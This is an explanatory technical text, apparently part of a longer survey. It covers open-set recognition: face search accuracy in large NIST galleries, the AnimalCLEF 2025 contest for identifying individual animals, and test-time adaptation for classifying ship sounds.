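FPIR and FNIR correspond to the false acceptance and false rejection rates, except that when R is 1, FNIR also counts searches that put the wrong person first.

Suppose a search ranks the right person third, with a score of 1.8. The search succeeds if an investigator reviews the top 50 candidates and there is no score threshold, but it is a miss if only the first candidate counts. With a threshold of 2.0, it is a miss no matter how many candidates the investigator reviews.

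### Watchlists, access control and investigations

Grother and colleagues distinguish three uses of face search, which need different settings.

| | Watchlist | Access control | Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | spotting a banned driver who applies for a licence under another name | boarding a cruise ship | identifying a suspect in a crime scene photograph |
| Is the person usually enrolled? | no | yes | not known |
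| Usual correct answer | nobody | one name | a list that includes the person, if enrolled |
| Threshold | high | high | zero |
| Human review | after an alarm | after a rejection | always |

In an investigation, the software typically returns a fixed number of candidates, such as the 50 most similar people, whatever their scores. A search for someone who is not enrolled therefore always returns candidates, so the false positive identification rate is 100% however good the software is. The reviewer has to do all of the rejecting. Grother (2026), in the talk *Face Recognition*, gives the wrongful arrests of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey as examples of what can follow.

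A licensing office can't have its staff review a list of candidates for every search. If it searched 10,000 photographs a day and got 50 candidates for each, they would have 500,000 pairs of faces to compare. A threshold that holds the false positive identification rate at 0.1% would reduce this to about ten false alarms a day, but the office would miss some banned drivers. On a cruise ship, a false positive is the more serious error because it may let a stranger on board, while a false negative only sends a passenger to a member of staff.

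Some systems fall between these settings. Grother describes a search with Clearview AI software that returned no candidates at a threshold of 45. Lowering the threshold to 42 produced two leads, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8. These scores are so close that a margin rule like the one for statues would probably reject both leads.

### How false positives grow with the gallery

Let f be the false match rate, the probability that a comparison between two different people scores above the threshold. One comparison avoids this error with probability 1 − f. If the errors are independent, all N comparisons in a search avoid it with probability (1 − f)^N, so

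FPIR = 1 − (1 − f)^N

When N × f is much smaller than 1, the false positive rate is close to N × f, so a gallery ten times as large gives ten times as many false positives. As N × f grows, the rate levels off towards 100%. The table uses a false match rate of one in a million.

| People enrolled | FPIR |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 12,000,000 | over 99.99% |

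Even the case in the first row can cause trouble. Grother's example is a casino with a watchlist of 500 known cheats and 10,000 visitors a day. At a false alarm rate of 0.05% per visitor, the casino gets five false alarms a day. That is probably more than the number of cheats who walk in on most days, so most alarms would be false. The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid had a similar problem. Its face recognition system produced thousands of false matches, according to the Federal Trade Commission, which barred the company from using such systems for five years.

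By the same formula, keeping FPIR at 0.1% with 12 million people requires a false match rate f of about 0.001 / 12,000,000, or one in 12 billion. Grother and colleagues do a similar calculation from their own test, in which 331,254 searches of 26.1 million photographs amount to 8.6 trillion comparisons. At an FPIR of 0.25%, those searches produce 828 false positives, or about one per 10 billion comparisons.

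Tests that compare faces in pairs usually report misses at false match rates far too high for searches of this size. Speaking for the face recognition company ROC, Klare (2025) argues in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* that these tests should use rates of one in 10 million or one in 100 million, because one in a million no longer separates the best algorithms. Even one in 100 million would give a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 11% with 12 million people enrolled.

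### Why real searches depart from the formula

The formula assumes that every comparison is equally likely to produce a false match. Suppose instead that 99% of people never match a stranger, and the other 1% match one stranger in 10,000, perhaps because their photographs are poor. The average false match rate is still one in a million. With a million people enrolled, nearly every search for someone in the 1% returns a false match, and no other search does. FPIR is therefore about 1%, while the formula predicts 63%.

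Grother reports that some algorithms also depart from the formula by keeping FPIR roughly constant as the gallery grows, presumably because they adjust their scores to the gallery. With the others, the operator has to raise the threshold as people are added, or FPIR will rise.

Errors can also be more common than a test on random pairs suggests, because such pairs almost never include twins. Grother and colleagues took pairs of twins, added one of each pair to a gallery of 640,000 people, and searched the gallery with a photograph of the other. The twins' scores against each other were often above a threshold strict enough to hold FPIR at 0.1%. Some fraternal twins scored below it, mostly brother and sister pairs.

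About 3% of people born in the United States are twins, and a national gallery of 12 million people holds about 3.5% of the population. If twins are as likely as anyone else to be in the gallery, and one twin's presence doesn't affect the other's, then roughly 0.1% of searches for unenrolled people involve somebody whose twin is enrolled. Not all of these would cause a false match, but other siblings, lookalikes and twins who get arrested together would add to the false matches. Pushing FPIR much below 0.1% is therefore hard without a threshold so high that it rejects many correct matches.

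Labelling errors set a similar limit. If the police recorded one person under two names, NIST may treat that person as unenrolled under one name while the gallery holds their photograph under the other. When the software finds the right person, the test counts the correct match as a false positive.

Poor photographs lower the score of the right person and can also raise the scores of strangers. Grother shows a face image of 32 × 24 pixels that scored high against a photograph of somebody else, and reports that turning the head to the side raises both kinds of error. A face that fills only a few pixels in a shop's camera image may therefore match many people in the gallery.

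### Who gets matched to whom

The false match rate also varies between groups of people. For one algorithm from 2023, with a single threshold, Grother reports rates of about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. Each rate comes from comparisons between people of the same sex, age group and country of birth. In most of the algorithms it has tested, NIST has found higher rates for women, East Asian and African people, and the old and the very young, though the differences vary a lot between algorithms. Some Chinese algorithms have low rates on Chinese faces, which fits the earlier finding that accuracy on a group depends on whether it was in the training data.

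The number of false positives in each group also depends on the make-up of the gallery. Grother gives an example of a gallery with 20,000 people from group A and 80,000 from group B. Two different people from A match at a rate of one in 100,000, two from B match at one in 10 million, and nobody matches across groups. A search for an unenrolled member of A then has an expected 20,000 / 100,000 = 0.2 false matches, and a search for an unenrolled member of B has 0.008. If the operator searches for 1,000 such people from each group, A gets about 200 false positives and B gets 8, so A has 96% of the errors with a fifth of the gallery.

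Differences of this size occur in actual searches. With a threshold set for an FPIR of 0.2%, one algorithm returned another East Asian woman in about 1 of 16 searches for East Asian women who were not enrolled. The rate for Eastern European men was about 1 in 1,300. An overall FPIR can hide such a gap, as the average over all classes did in the ImageNet tests. Grother advises operators to measure the rates in their own population and to raise the threshold or change the algorithm if the rates differ too much between groups.

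### Accuracy with 12 million people enrolled

NIST published its first results for a gallery of this size in 2018. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, tested algorithms submitted up to June of that year, and the 2019 report added those submitted in the autumn. The table shows the lowest miss rates among the results they highlight for a gallery with one recent photograph per person.

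| Algorithms submitted | Right person not ranked first, no threshold | Right person missed at an FPIR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| by June 2018 | 0.45% | 10.7% |
| autumn 2018 | 0.31% | 5.8% |

The two columns describe different algorithms. Microsoft's algorithm was the most accurate without a threshold in June 2018, but it missed 15.8% of people at an FPIR of 0.1%. In thousands of searches, the right person came first but scored too low to clear the threshold. An automatic watchlist would miss these people, though an investigator who looks at every list would find them.

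Gallery size seems to matter much more when searches use a threshold. At an FPIR of 0.1%, an algorithm from the Chinese company Yitu missed 1.6% of people when searching a gallery of 1.6 million and 12.4% when searching the gallery of 12 million. The two tests used different sets of mugshots, so size may not account for the whole difference.

These figures are old, and the best algorithms have since improved a great deal. Grother, Ngan and Watson, in *NIST Symposium*, report results for Klare's company, then called Rank One Computing. With 1.6 million people enrolled and an FPIR of 1%, its miss rate fell from 31% in 2018 to under 0.3% in 2023.

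In NIST's March 2025 update, the Japanese company NEC had the lowest error rate for a database of 12 million people, 0.07%, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. The article doesn't give the FPIR, so it is unclear whether to compare this figure with the 0.31% or the 5.8% in the table. If the 0.31% is the right comparison, part of the improvement may come from cleaner data, because in the 2019 report that rate fell to 0.13% once NIST discounted side views, images without a face and wrongly labelled photographs. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in NIST's 12 million test, but its announcement gives no error rate.

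The remaining difficulty is keeping misses low at very low false positive rates. *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations* (Grother, 2025) reports that misses have fallen since 2018 but still rise steeply below a certain false positive identification rate. This happens because the highest-scoring strangers score as high as many of the correct matches. For the best algorithm in the 2019 report, the steep rise began at about one false positive in 400 searches.

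Klare asked in 2025 whether the remaining errors in the mugshot tests come from twins, lookalikes, poor photographs or wrong labels. In 2026 Grother attributed them to twins, siblings and people listed under two names. If that is right, some of these errors are not caused by the software, and better embeddings can't remove them. Klare suggests that systems may have to use other information to tell identical twins apart.

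All these results are for mugshots, which a photographer takes in good light with the person facing the camera. Grother and colleagues also tested photographs by journalists and amateurs. At an FPIR of 1%, eight leading algorithms from 2018 missed 31% to 38% of people in those photographs, compared with 0.4% to 2.8% in mugshots.

### Ageing

Gallery photographs also go out of date. Grother and colleagues enrolled the earliest photograph of 3.1 million adults and searched with 10.3 million later ones. The table shows how often two algorithms missed the right person.

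| Algorithm and setting | Up to 2 years later | 14 to 18 years later |
|---|---|---|
| NEC, no threshold | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| NEC, FPIR 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Microsoft, no threshold | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Microsoft, FPIR 0.1% | 2.7% | 25.9% |

Ageing lowers the right person's score well before a stranger scores higher, so it does the most harm when a search uses a threshold. Algorithms also differ greatly. After 14 to 18 years, NEC's algorithm missed as many people at the strict threshold as Microsoft's had in the first two years.

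Faces change faster in adolescence. Grother gives results for a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm searching a gallery of 1.6 million photographs taken at US border crossings. Among people enrolled in their early teens, the algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men ten years later. Recognition worked best for people enrolled between the ages of 30 and 60. The only remedy is to take a new photograph from time to time, as happens when people renew their passports.

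### Predicting accuracy with more classes

NIST can measure searches among 12 million people because it has their photographs. Most developers have far fewer classes to test on but want to know how accurate their system will be when the gallery grows. In *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes*, Slavutsky and Benjamini offer a method for predicting closed-set accuracy.

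For each query, let C be the share of all possible wrong classes that score lower than the right one. A gallery of k classes contains k − 1 wrong ones. If they are a random sample, the right class beats them all with probability C^(k−1). Averaging over the queries gives

expected accuracy with k classes = average of C^(k−1)

Each query's C has to be raised to the power before averaging. Suppose every query in system A has C = 0.99, while in system B 90% of queries have C = 1 and the rest have C = 0.9.

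| Classes in the gallery | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 99% |
| 101 | 37% | 90% |

Systems A and B perform about the same on a test with two classes. As the gallery grows, system A's accuracy quickly collapses, while system B fails on its few hard queries early and then changes little.

Face search resembles system B. In the 2019 report, the most accurate algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.26% of searches with 640,000 people enrolled and in 0.31% with 12 million. If all searches had been equally hard, the formula would have given 4.8% at 12 million. Grother and colleagues found that for some of the better algorithms, misses grow roughly as N^0.06. Extending that curve to 100 million people gives about 0.35%, though nobody has shown that the curve holds at that size.

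In a small test, it is hard to estimate C for the queries that matter. With 100 classes, a query with C = 0.9999 has its right class outscore all 99 wrong ones about 99% of the time, so it is usually indistinguishable from a query with C = 1. With 10,000 classes, this would happen only 37% of the time. Slavutsky and Benjamini therefore train a small neural network, CleaneX, to estimate C from each query's scores for the right and wrong classes. They adjust the network until the formula reproduces the accuracies observed with small numbers of classes, then apply the formula to larger numbers. They report that its predictions were markedly better than those of earlier methods in simulations and on real data for recognising objects, faces and patterns of brain activity.

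The method requires that adding classes leave the existing embeddings unchanged, which is true of a gallery with a fixed network. It also requires the new classes to come from the same population as the tested ones, so a shift from mostly blond to mostly dark-haired people, for example, would make its predictions unreliable. It predicts only how often the right class comes first, so an operator can't use it to estimate how many strangers will be falsely matched to someone in a larger gallery.

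## Recognising individual animals, some of them new: AnimalCLEF 2025

Biologists who count wild animals from photographs have much smaller galleries than the police, but births and migration keep bringing in animals that nobody has enrolled. In the AnimalCLEF 2025 contest, teams had to name the enrolled animals and flag the others as new. The organisers, Adam, Papafitsoros and colleagues, report in *Overview of AnimalCLEF 2025* (2025) that 230 teams took part.

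### Lynxes, salamanders and sea turtles

As with the cattle, each animal is a class. For each query photograph, the system had to name an animal from the gallery or answer "new".

| Species | Gallery photographs | Gallery animals | Query photographs | Known animals in queries | New animals in queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurasian lynx | 2,957 | 77 | 946 | 19 | 22 |
| Fire salamander | 1,388 | 587 | 689 | 59 | 49 |
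| Loggerhead sea turtle | 8,729 | 438 | 500 | 50 | 50 |

Of the 249 animals in the queries, 121 were new. In the galleries, lynxes have an average of 38 photographs each, taken by automatic cameras, while more than half of the salamanders have only one. If that photograph shows the salamander's belly and the query shows its back, there is no shared pattern to compare.

### Two accuracies and their geometric mean

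The organisers scored known and new animals separately:

- balanced accuracy on known individuals (BAKS) = for each known animal, the share of its photographs that get the right name, averaged over the animals
- balanced accuracy on unknown individuals (BAUS) = for each new animal, the share of its photographs that get the answer "new", averaged over the animals
- score = √(BAKS × BAUS)

They also average over the three species, so each species counts equally. Suppose a system correctly names all nine photographs of one lynx and misnames the only photograph of another. Its plain accuracy is 90%, but its balanced accuracy is 50% because each lynx counts equally.

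The score is a geometric mean because an arithmetic mean would give credit to a useless system. The organisers explain on the contest's ImageCLEF page that a system that always answers "new" gets 0% on known animals and 100% on new ones. The arithmetic mean of these is 50%, and the geometric mean is 0%.

The organisers provided two baselines. MegaDescriptor, the animal recognition network from the cattle study, scored 0.309 with a threshold on its similarity score. Adding a comparison of local details raised this to 0.443. The winning team scored 0.713.

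Adam and colleagues also report that "the provided baseline" reached 0.992 on new animals but only 0.209 on known ones, without stating which baseline they mean. The geometric mean of the two figures is 0.455, close to the second baseline's 0.443. An experiment in *Meta-Algorithm for Open-Set Animal Re-ID*, by the runner-up, Semenova, rules out the first baseline. Raising MegaDescriptor's threshold from 0.60 to 0.74 lifted its score from 0.309 to 0.373. A higher threshold only turns names into "new" answers, so it can't improve accuracy on known animals. The gain must have come from new animals, where an accuracy of 0.992 would have left almost no room for improvement.

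### How the entries worked

Most of the entries described in the teams' papers had four steps.

The system first compares the query's whole-image embedding with those of all gallery photographs and keeps the most similar ones, 300 in Semenova's system. MegaDescriptor was trained on about 140,000 photographs of 23 species. MiewID, a smaller network, was trained on 225,000 photographs of 64 species and does better on species that are new to both. Training on animals matters here. In *DS@GT AnimalCLEF* (Miyaguchi, Maruthaiyannan and Clark, 2025), DINOv2, which did well on the statues without further training, scored 0.189, compared with 0.260 for MegaDescriptor under the same procedure.

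An embedding summarises the whole photograph and can lose the exact arrangement of spots. A second kind of network picks out distinctive points, such as the corner of a spot, and describes the area around each. Another network matches points between two photographs and gives each match a confidence. The local score is the number of matches whose confidence exceeds a cutoff, usually about 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.5, four matches with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 give a score of 3. This is slow because it has to run for every pair of photographs. Even with 300 candidates per query, Semenova's five matchers took 27 hours on a powerful graphics processor.

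A similarity score is at most 1, while a count of matching points can run into the hundreds, so a plain average would mostly reflect the count. *WildFusion* (Cermak, Picek and colleagues, 2024) converts each score into an estimate of the probability that the two photographs show the same animal, then averages the estimates. To convert the scores, it fits a curve that rises with the score, using pairs already known to show the same animal or different ones. If 70% of the pairs with about 30 matching points show the same animal, a count of 30 becomes 0.70.

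In this invented example, the query shows animal B.

| Candidate | Similarity score | Matching points | Plain average | Calibrated scores | Calibrated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal A | 0.40 | 30 | 15.2 | 0.05 and 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Animal B | 0.85 | 25 | 12.9 | 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.75 |

Calibrating a single score would not change which candidate comes first, because the calibration curve never falls, so calibration matters only when a system combines scores. Cermak and colleagues' method averaged 84.0% accuracy in closed-set tests on 17 animal datasets, compared with 75.5% for MegaDescriptor.

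The calibrated scores can be read as probabilities only when the mix of matching and non-matching pairs is the same as in the data used to fit the curve. In *Fusion of Global and Local Descriptors with Feature Calibration*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), whose entry came 44th, used 1,000 pairs of each kind. In a real search nearly all pairs are non-matching, so a calibrated score of 0.5 would mean much less than an even chance of a match.

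**A threshold for "new".** The system applies the similarity rule from the statues, not the margin rule, to the best candidate's final score.

### What each step added

The winners, Pakhomov, Demidov and colleagues (2025), in *Individual Wildlife Recognition via Hybrid Global-Local Matching and Segmentation-Aware Filtering*, report their score after each change.

| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| MegaDescriptor embeddings only | 0.369 |
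| MiewID instead of MegaDescriptor | 0.412 |
| Local matching added | 0.624 |
| Salamanders cut out of their backgrounds | 0.639 |
| Embedding score added to the matching scores | 0.648 |
| Weighted instead of plain average | 0.668 |
| Number of candidates tuned, more points matched | 0.713 |

Local matching added 21 points, more than all the other changes together. Semenova also gained 21 points from it. In *Gradient Boosting Similarity in Entity Matching*, Fedorchenko and Arefiev (2025), who came seventh, used it to roughly double their score, from about 0.3 to 0.6. Other additions gave much smaller gains for the effort. One of Semenova's re-ranking steps took 38 hours of computing for the lynxes alone and added 0.4 points.

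Removing backgrounds helped the winners but lowered Kim and colleagues' score from 0.532 to 0.497. The winners had outlined the salamanders in 817 photographs and trained a network on them, mainly to remove the fingers of the person holding the animal. Kim and colleagues used a general-purpose tool and suspect that its outlines were unreliable.

### Rankings by species

Most teams scored about the same on sea turtles, so the ranking depended on the results for lynxes and salamanders. Semenova's team had the best results on salamanders and sea turtles but came 25th on lynxes. The winners did well on all three. Adam and colleagues calculate that combining the best results of these two teams would have given a score of 0.734.

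Only 19 known lynxes appear in the queries, so a system that fails on every photograph of one of them loses 5 points of accuracy on known lynxes. A difference of a few points between two teams may therefore reflect results on only one or two animals.

Pakhomov and colleagues did worst on salamanders in their per-species scores, and so did Fedorchenko and Arefiev. Both teams' scores average higher than their contest results, so the per-species scores probably come from the teams' own validation data.

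### Too many "new" animals

Among the top 50 teams, accuracy on new animals was between 0.9 and 1.0. The overview gives this range as the accuracy on known animals, but if that were right, all 50 teams would have beaten the winning score. The winners scored 0.713, so their balanced accuracy on known animals must have been only a little over 0.5.

The precision of "new" answers, the share of them that were right, was only 0.5 to 0.6. Adam and colleagues conclude that the teams called about twice as many animals new as were actually new, though the ranges they give put the factor between 1.5 and 2. Semenova's best entry answered "new" for 70% of the lynx photographs, 59% of the salamanders and 56% of the turtles, or about 1,360 of the 2,135 queries. If its precision was also 0.5 to 0.6, between 540 and 680 of these photographs showed animals that were in the gallery.

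An invented test with 100 photographs, each of a different animal, gives figures much like those of the leading teams.

| Photographs | Right name | Wrong name | "New" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of known animals | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| 40 of new animals | – | 2 | 38 |

Accuracy is 30/60 = 0.50 on known animals and 38/40 = 0.95 on new ones, so the score is 0.69. The system answered "new" 65 times and was right 38 times, a precision of 0.58.

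If the 27 known animals called "new" had received wrong names instead, both accuracies and the score would be the same, but every "new" answer would be right. The contest score counts both mistakes equally, which probably explains why the teams so often called known animals "new". When a system can't match a known animal to the right name, answering "new" scores no worse than giving a wrong name, and the higher threshold that produces this answer also correctly flags more of the new animals.

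### What this does to a population count

Giving an animal the wrong name puts the sighting in another animal's record, while labelling a known animal as new can add a nonexistent animal to a biologist's records.

False "new" answers also distort estimates of population size, which include animals that nobody photographed. Suppose a gallery holds 50 lynxes, and a later survey photographs 40, 20 of them from the gallery. Since half of the surveyed lynxes were in the gallery, the gallery probably holds about half of the population, so the estimate is 50 × 40 / 20 = 100 lynxes. If the system recognises only 10 of the 20 and calls the rest new, the estimate doubles to 50 × 40 / 10 = 200.

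People make the same mistake, though less often. Johansson, Samelius and colleagues (2020) photographed 16 captive snow leopards and asked eight people to sort 40 sets of the pictures by animal (*Identification errors in camera-trap studies result in systematic population overestimation*). The observers split one animal's pictures into two animals in 11% of cases and merged two animals into one in 4%. Population estimates based on their sorting were 35% too high on average. Experience helped only a little, since experts still misclassified 10% of the sets.

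In the contest, however, the best systems probably mislabelled more than a third of the photographs of known animals as new. Biologists could reduce these errors by comparing "new" photographs with the most similar animals in the gallery, but they would have to check every such photograph because nearly half of the "new" answers were wrong.

The contest also did not require systems to determine whether ten "new" photographs showed ten animals or one, which matters for counting animals too. AnimalCLEF 2026 replaced the task with grouping photographs by individual, according to *DS@GT ARC at AnimalCLEF 2026* (2026).

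### Choosing the threshold

The threshold had a large effect on the weaker systems. Semenova raised MegaDescriptor's score from 0.309 to 0.373 with a better single threshold and to 0.406 with a separate threshold for each species, without changing the network. The best thresholds also varied widely between systems.

| System | Lynx | Salamander | Sea turtle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaDescriptor alone (Semenova) | 0.655 | 0.770 | 0.745 |
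| Embeddings and local matching (Semenova) | 0.395 | 0.120 | 0.160 |
| Winning system (Pakhomov and colleagues) | 0.119 | 0.054 | 0.080 |

Salamanders needed the highest threshold with embeddings alone and the lowest once local matching was included. This may be because a network that summarises the whole image gives all salamanders similar embeddings, while two different salamanders share few matching spots. A threshold chosen for one species or system cannot be relied on for another.

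The exact threshold matters less near the best value. Tan and Wang (2025), who came 34th, tried values from 0.3 to 0.8 in *Open-set Animal Re-identification via Multilevel Feature Fusion*. Their score rose and then fell, and was generally best at about 0.4. On the *WildlifeReID-10k* collection, MiewID's score peaked at 0.651 and changed little between thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7.

The best threshold was hard to find without seeing the test data. Fedorchenko and Arefiev imitated the contest by splitting their data by date and treating 20% of the animals as new. A threshold of 0.60 scored higher than 0.75 on their validation data (0.686 against 0.681) but lower on the contest's hidden queries (0.618 against 0.629). Miyaguchi and colleagues also had trouble building a validation set that predicted their contest score.

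Semenova used feedback from the contest to set thresholds. Teams could see their scores on 31% of the queries during the contest, while the other 69% decided the final ranking. Scores were best when the system labelled about 70% of lynxes, 60% of salamanders and 60% of turtles as new, so Semenova set later thresholds to stay close to those shares. The scores held up on the hidden queries, but these came from the same test set. A biologist in the field has no such scores to tune against and doesn't know in advance what share of the animals will be new.

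### Leakage and the date of a photograph

For testing, the contest used photographs of turtles and salamanders from 2024, and it gave teams a gallery that ended in 2023. Many earlier tests divided photographs at random, which allows the same kind of leakage as in the statue photographs.

*WildlifeReID-10k*, which teams could also use for training, avoids this in two ways. Where photographs have dates, it puts the oldest sightings of each animal, about 85%, in the training set and the later ones in the test set. Where they don't, it links any two photographs of the same animal whose DINOv2 embeddings have a similarity score above a limit. Linked photographs count as one encounter and stay together in the training set.

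They checked the second method on photographs that do have dates. With a limit of 0.97 for all datasets, it found 5,601 near-duplicates among 45,637 images and wrongly grouped 685. With a limit chosen by eye for each dataset, it found 8,206 and wrongly grouped 464, so they used the separate limits.

They then tested MiewID on both kinds of split. The open-set score is the area under the curve that plots accuracy on new animals against accuracy on known ones as the threshold changes.

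| Photographs | Split | Closed-set accuracy | Open-set area |
|---|---|---|---|
| With dates | random | 81.5% | 72.6% |
| With dates | by date | 69.2% | 55.9% |
| Without dates | random | 80.8% | 66.1% |
| Without dates | by similarity | 79.3% | 63.6% |

Splitting by date lowered the open-set figure by 16.7 points and closed-set accuracy by 12.3. (The paper's text gives 12.3 as the open-set difference, but its table shows otherwise.) Leakage accounts for only part of this drop, because an animal photographed years later may have grown or gained scars, which makes the test harder even for a system that ignores the background.

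The drop is smaller for photographs without dates, perhaps because those datasets contain fewer near-duplicates or because the similarity method misses encounters in which the animal moved or turned between shots. MiewID's training data included some of the same photographs, so the values in all four rows are probably higher than they would be for a species it had never seen.

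## Ship sounds and other streams that change during the test

The AnimalCLEF teams received their query photographs as one finished set, but a hydrophone (an underwater microphone) delivers sound continuously while conditions change. Storms raise the noise, technicians replace the instrument, and unfamiliar types of ship pass by. *Multi-Spectrogram Test-Time Adaptation* (Hu, Ding and Jiang, 2026) presents MSTA, a system built to identify known ship types in such a stream and reject everything else.

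The first test uses DeepShip, a set of 609 recordings of cargo ships, passenger ships, tankers and tugs, cut into five-second clips. Each of its four rounds leaves one ship type out of training to serve as the unknown class and also adds background noise with no ship in it. The test stream has 3,769 clips and passes through seven simulated scenes, including other hydrophones, louder noise and an echo. A second test trains on all four types and runs on ShipsEar, a collection recorded in other waters with other equipment, where seven more vessel types are unknown.

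### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model during use, with only the unlabelled inputs it receives. TENT, a widely used method, changes a few of the network's weights after each batch to lower the entropy of its predictions, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many classes. If noise has reduced the network's predicted probability that a clip is a tug to 60%, TENT raises it.

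This helps if the ship really is a tug. If it is an unknown type, the same step makes the network more confident in a wrong name and changes weights that it will use for the next ship. *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) calls this damage "negative adaptation". Open-set test-time adaptation therefore has to adjust to known classes that look or sound different while rejecting unknown ones without learning from them. Several methods split each batch into probably known and probably unknown inputs, then lower the entropy of the network's predictions on the first group and raise it on the second, much like the even-spread loss in few-shot training.

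### A batch from a single ship

Researchers developed most of these methods on image benchmarks, where every batch mixes many classes. A passing ship, however, produces dozens of clips in a row. MSTA and competing methods receive 16 clips at a time, or 80 seconds of sound, so all 16 often come from one ship.

Batch normalisation shows why this matters. This step in many networks subtracts a feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Both normally come from the training data, but many adaptive methods calculate them from the current batch. Suppose a feature is 2 for tugs and 6 for cargo ships, with a training mean of 4, and a new hydrophone adds 3 to every value. The table leaves out the division.

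| Situation | Mean subtracted | Tug becomes | Cargo ship becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| New hydrophone, training mean | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| New hydrophone, mean of a mixed batch | 7 | −2 | 2 |
| New hydrophone, mean of a one-ship batch | 5 or 9 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the mean of a mixed batch removes the hydrophone's effect exactly, but if the whole batch comes from one ship, it also removes the difference between tugs and cargo ships. Splitting the batch into known and unknown clips also fails when every clip comes from one known ship, because there are no unknown clips to find.

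Hu and colleagues measured only accuracy on known ship types, not rejection. Three adaptive methods classified about 72% of clips correctly when the clips within each scene were in random order, but only 41% to 43% when they arrived one recording at a time. The same network without adaptation classified 68.8% correctly in both cases.

*Von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model with Dynamic Shrinkage for Realistic Test-Time Transduction* (2026) describes benchmarks that imitate such streams by limiting each batch to a few classes or, at the extreme, delivering every example of one class before the next begins. The order can also help, since the next clip probably comes from the same ship. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports gains from using the order of camera-trap images, wearable-sensor data and social media posts. Its method has an optional check that returns to the original predictions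 when the order carries no information.

### What MSTA keeps fixed and what it adapts

MSTA turns each clip into four kinds of spectrogram, pictures of how a sound's energy is spread over frequency and time. Its encoders, the networks that turn these pictures into embeddings, stay frozen during use. One group of encoders also learned in training to tell which recording a clip came from. This makes them keep details that a ship-type classifier could discard, as the skin lesion networks did, and helps them spot background noise, which resembles no training recording. A second group trained on all four spectrograms together and is better at spotting unseen ship types.

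The rejection score combines a clip's distance to the nearest class mean with its distance to nearby training clips. Unknown ships cannot corrupt the score because it comes only from frozen encoders. The system adapts in three places outside this score.

- **The input.** MSTA keeps a running estimate of how the sound's average spectrum differs from the training data and corrects for the part that a hydrophone or an echo could explain.
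- **The decision.** Within one recording, each new smoothed score is 80% the previous smoothed score and 20% the current clip's score. If the running score is 1.0 and one odd clip scores 3.0, the result is only 1.4. The threshold is the value that best divides the latest 600 scores into two groups, within limits set beforehand on separate calibration recordings. MSTA also switches between two sets of encoders when the scores suggest a large change in conditions.
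- **The classifier.** A small part of the classifier keeps learning from clips that it names with confidence. It has one of eleven votes on the ship type and none on rejection. In an earlier version, giving it half the weight lowered the overall result from 54.0 to 50.8, because it drifted towards the type of whichever ship was passing.

### The H-score

Hu and colleagues' main measure is the H-score, the harmonic mean of two rates:

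H = 2AR / (A + R)

A is the share of known inputs that the system accepts and names correctly, and R is the share of unknown inputs that it rejects. The table compares three invented systems.

| System | A | R | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | H-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 60% | 55% | 57.5 | 57.4 | 57.4 |
| Rarely rejects | 90% | 10% | 50 | 30 | 18 |
| Always rejects | 0% | 100% | 50 | 0 | 0 |

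Like the geometric mean in the animal contest, the H-score is zero for a system that always answers "unknown", but it drops further when accuracy on known and unknown classes is unbalanced. *Tightening Classification Boundaries in Open Set Domain Adaptation through Unknown Exploitation* (2023) recommends it over plain accuracy because plain accuracy depends on the share of test inputs that are unknown. However, *OVANet* (2021) points out that the H-score always weights known and unknown classes equally, regardless of the user's needs. *Universal Domain Adaptation from Foundation Models* (2023) notes that it is meaningless when the data contain no unknown classes, as could happen in a month when no unfamiliar ship sounds are recorded.

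Researchers also use the name "H-score" for different formulas. *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* (Yang, Chen and Huang, 2026) combines closed-set accuracy with AUROC instead of the rejection rate. Under that formula, a system with 50% closed-set accuracy that guesses at random which inputs are unknown scores 50. Under Hu and colleagues' formula, a system that never rejects anything scores 0. H-scores from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

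### Results on ship sounds

MSTA's mean H-score over three test streams was 57.2. The streams differ in the order of recordings and in the simulated conditions. Each figure averages the DeepShip and ShipsEar tests in both recording order and shuffled order.

| System | Mean H-score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network, best fixed rejection rule | 28.0 |
| Best existing adaptive method | 33.9 |
| Best adaptive method after changes for recording order | 39.9 |
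| Several frozen encoders and pretrained audio models, no adaptation | 42.7 |
| The same with smoothing, a moving threshold and a learning classifier | 53.4 |
| Full MSTA | 57.2 |

The method in the fourth row beats every competing adaptive method without adapting. About half of MSTA's lead over the ordinary network comes from better frozen networks, and most of the rest comes from adaptation. Part of the lead over the adaptive methods may also come from the pretrained audio models, which most of those methods lacked.

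A score of 57.2 is still low for practical use. On the main DeepShip stream, MSTA rejected 61% of unknown clips but also 32% of known ones. Its H-score of 60.2 implies that it accepted and correctly named about 59% of known clips. MSTA separated known ships from background noise almost perfectly (AUROC 0.978) but from unseen ship types only weakly (0.666), so here too, near unknown classes were much harder to detect than far ones.

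Some of the apparent detection of new ship types is detection of new vessels. Hu and colleagues used different recordings for training and testing, but one vessel often has several recordings. Of the 92 test recordings they could match to a vessel, 68 came from a vessel that was also in training. Among clips of known types, MSTA rejected 30% from those vessels and 45% from vessels that were not in training. The AUROC for separating known types from unseen ones was 0.710 for the familiar vessels but only 0.543 for the new ones, so the system could barely tell a tug that was not in training from a ship of a new type.

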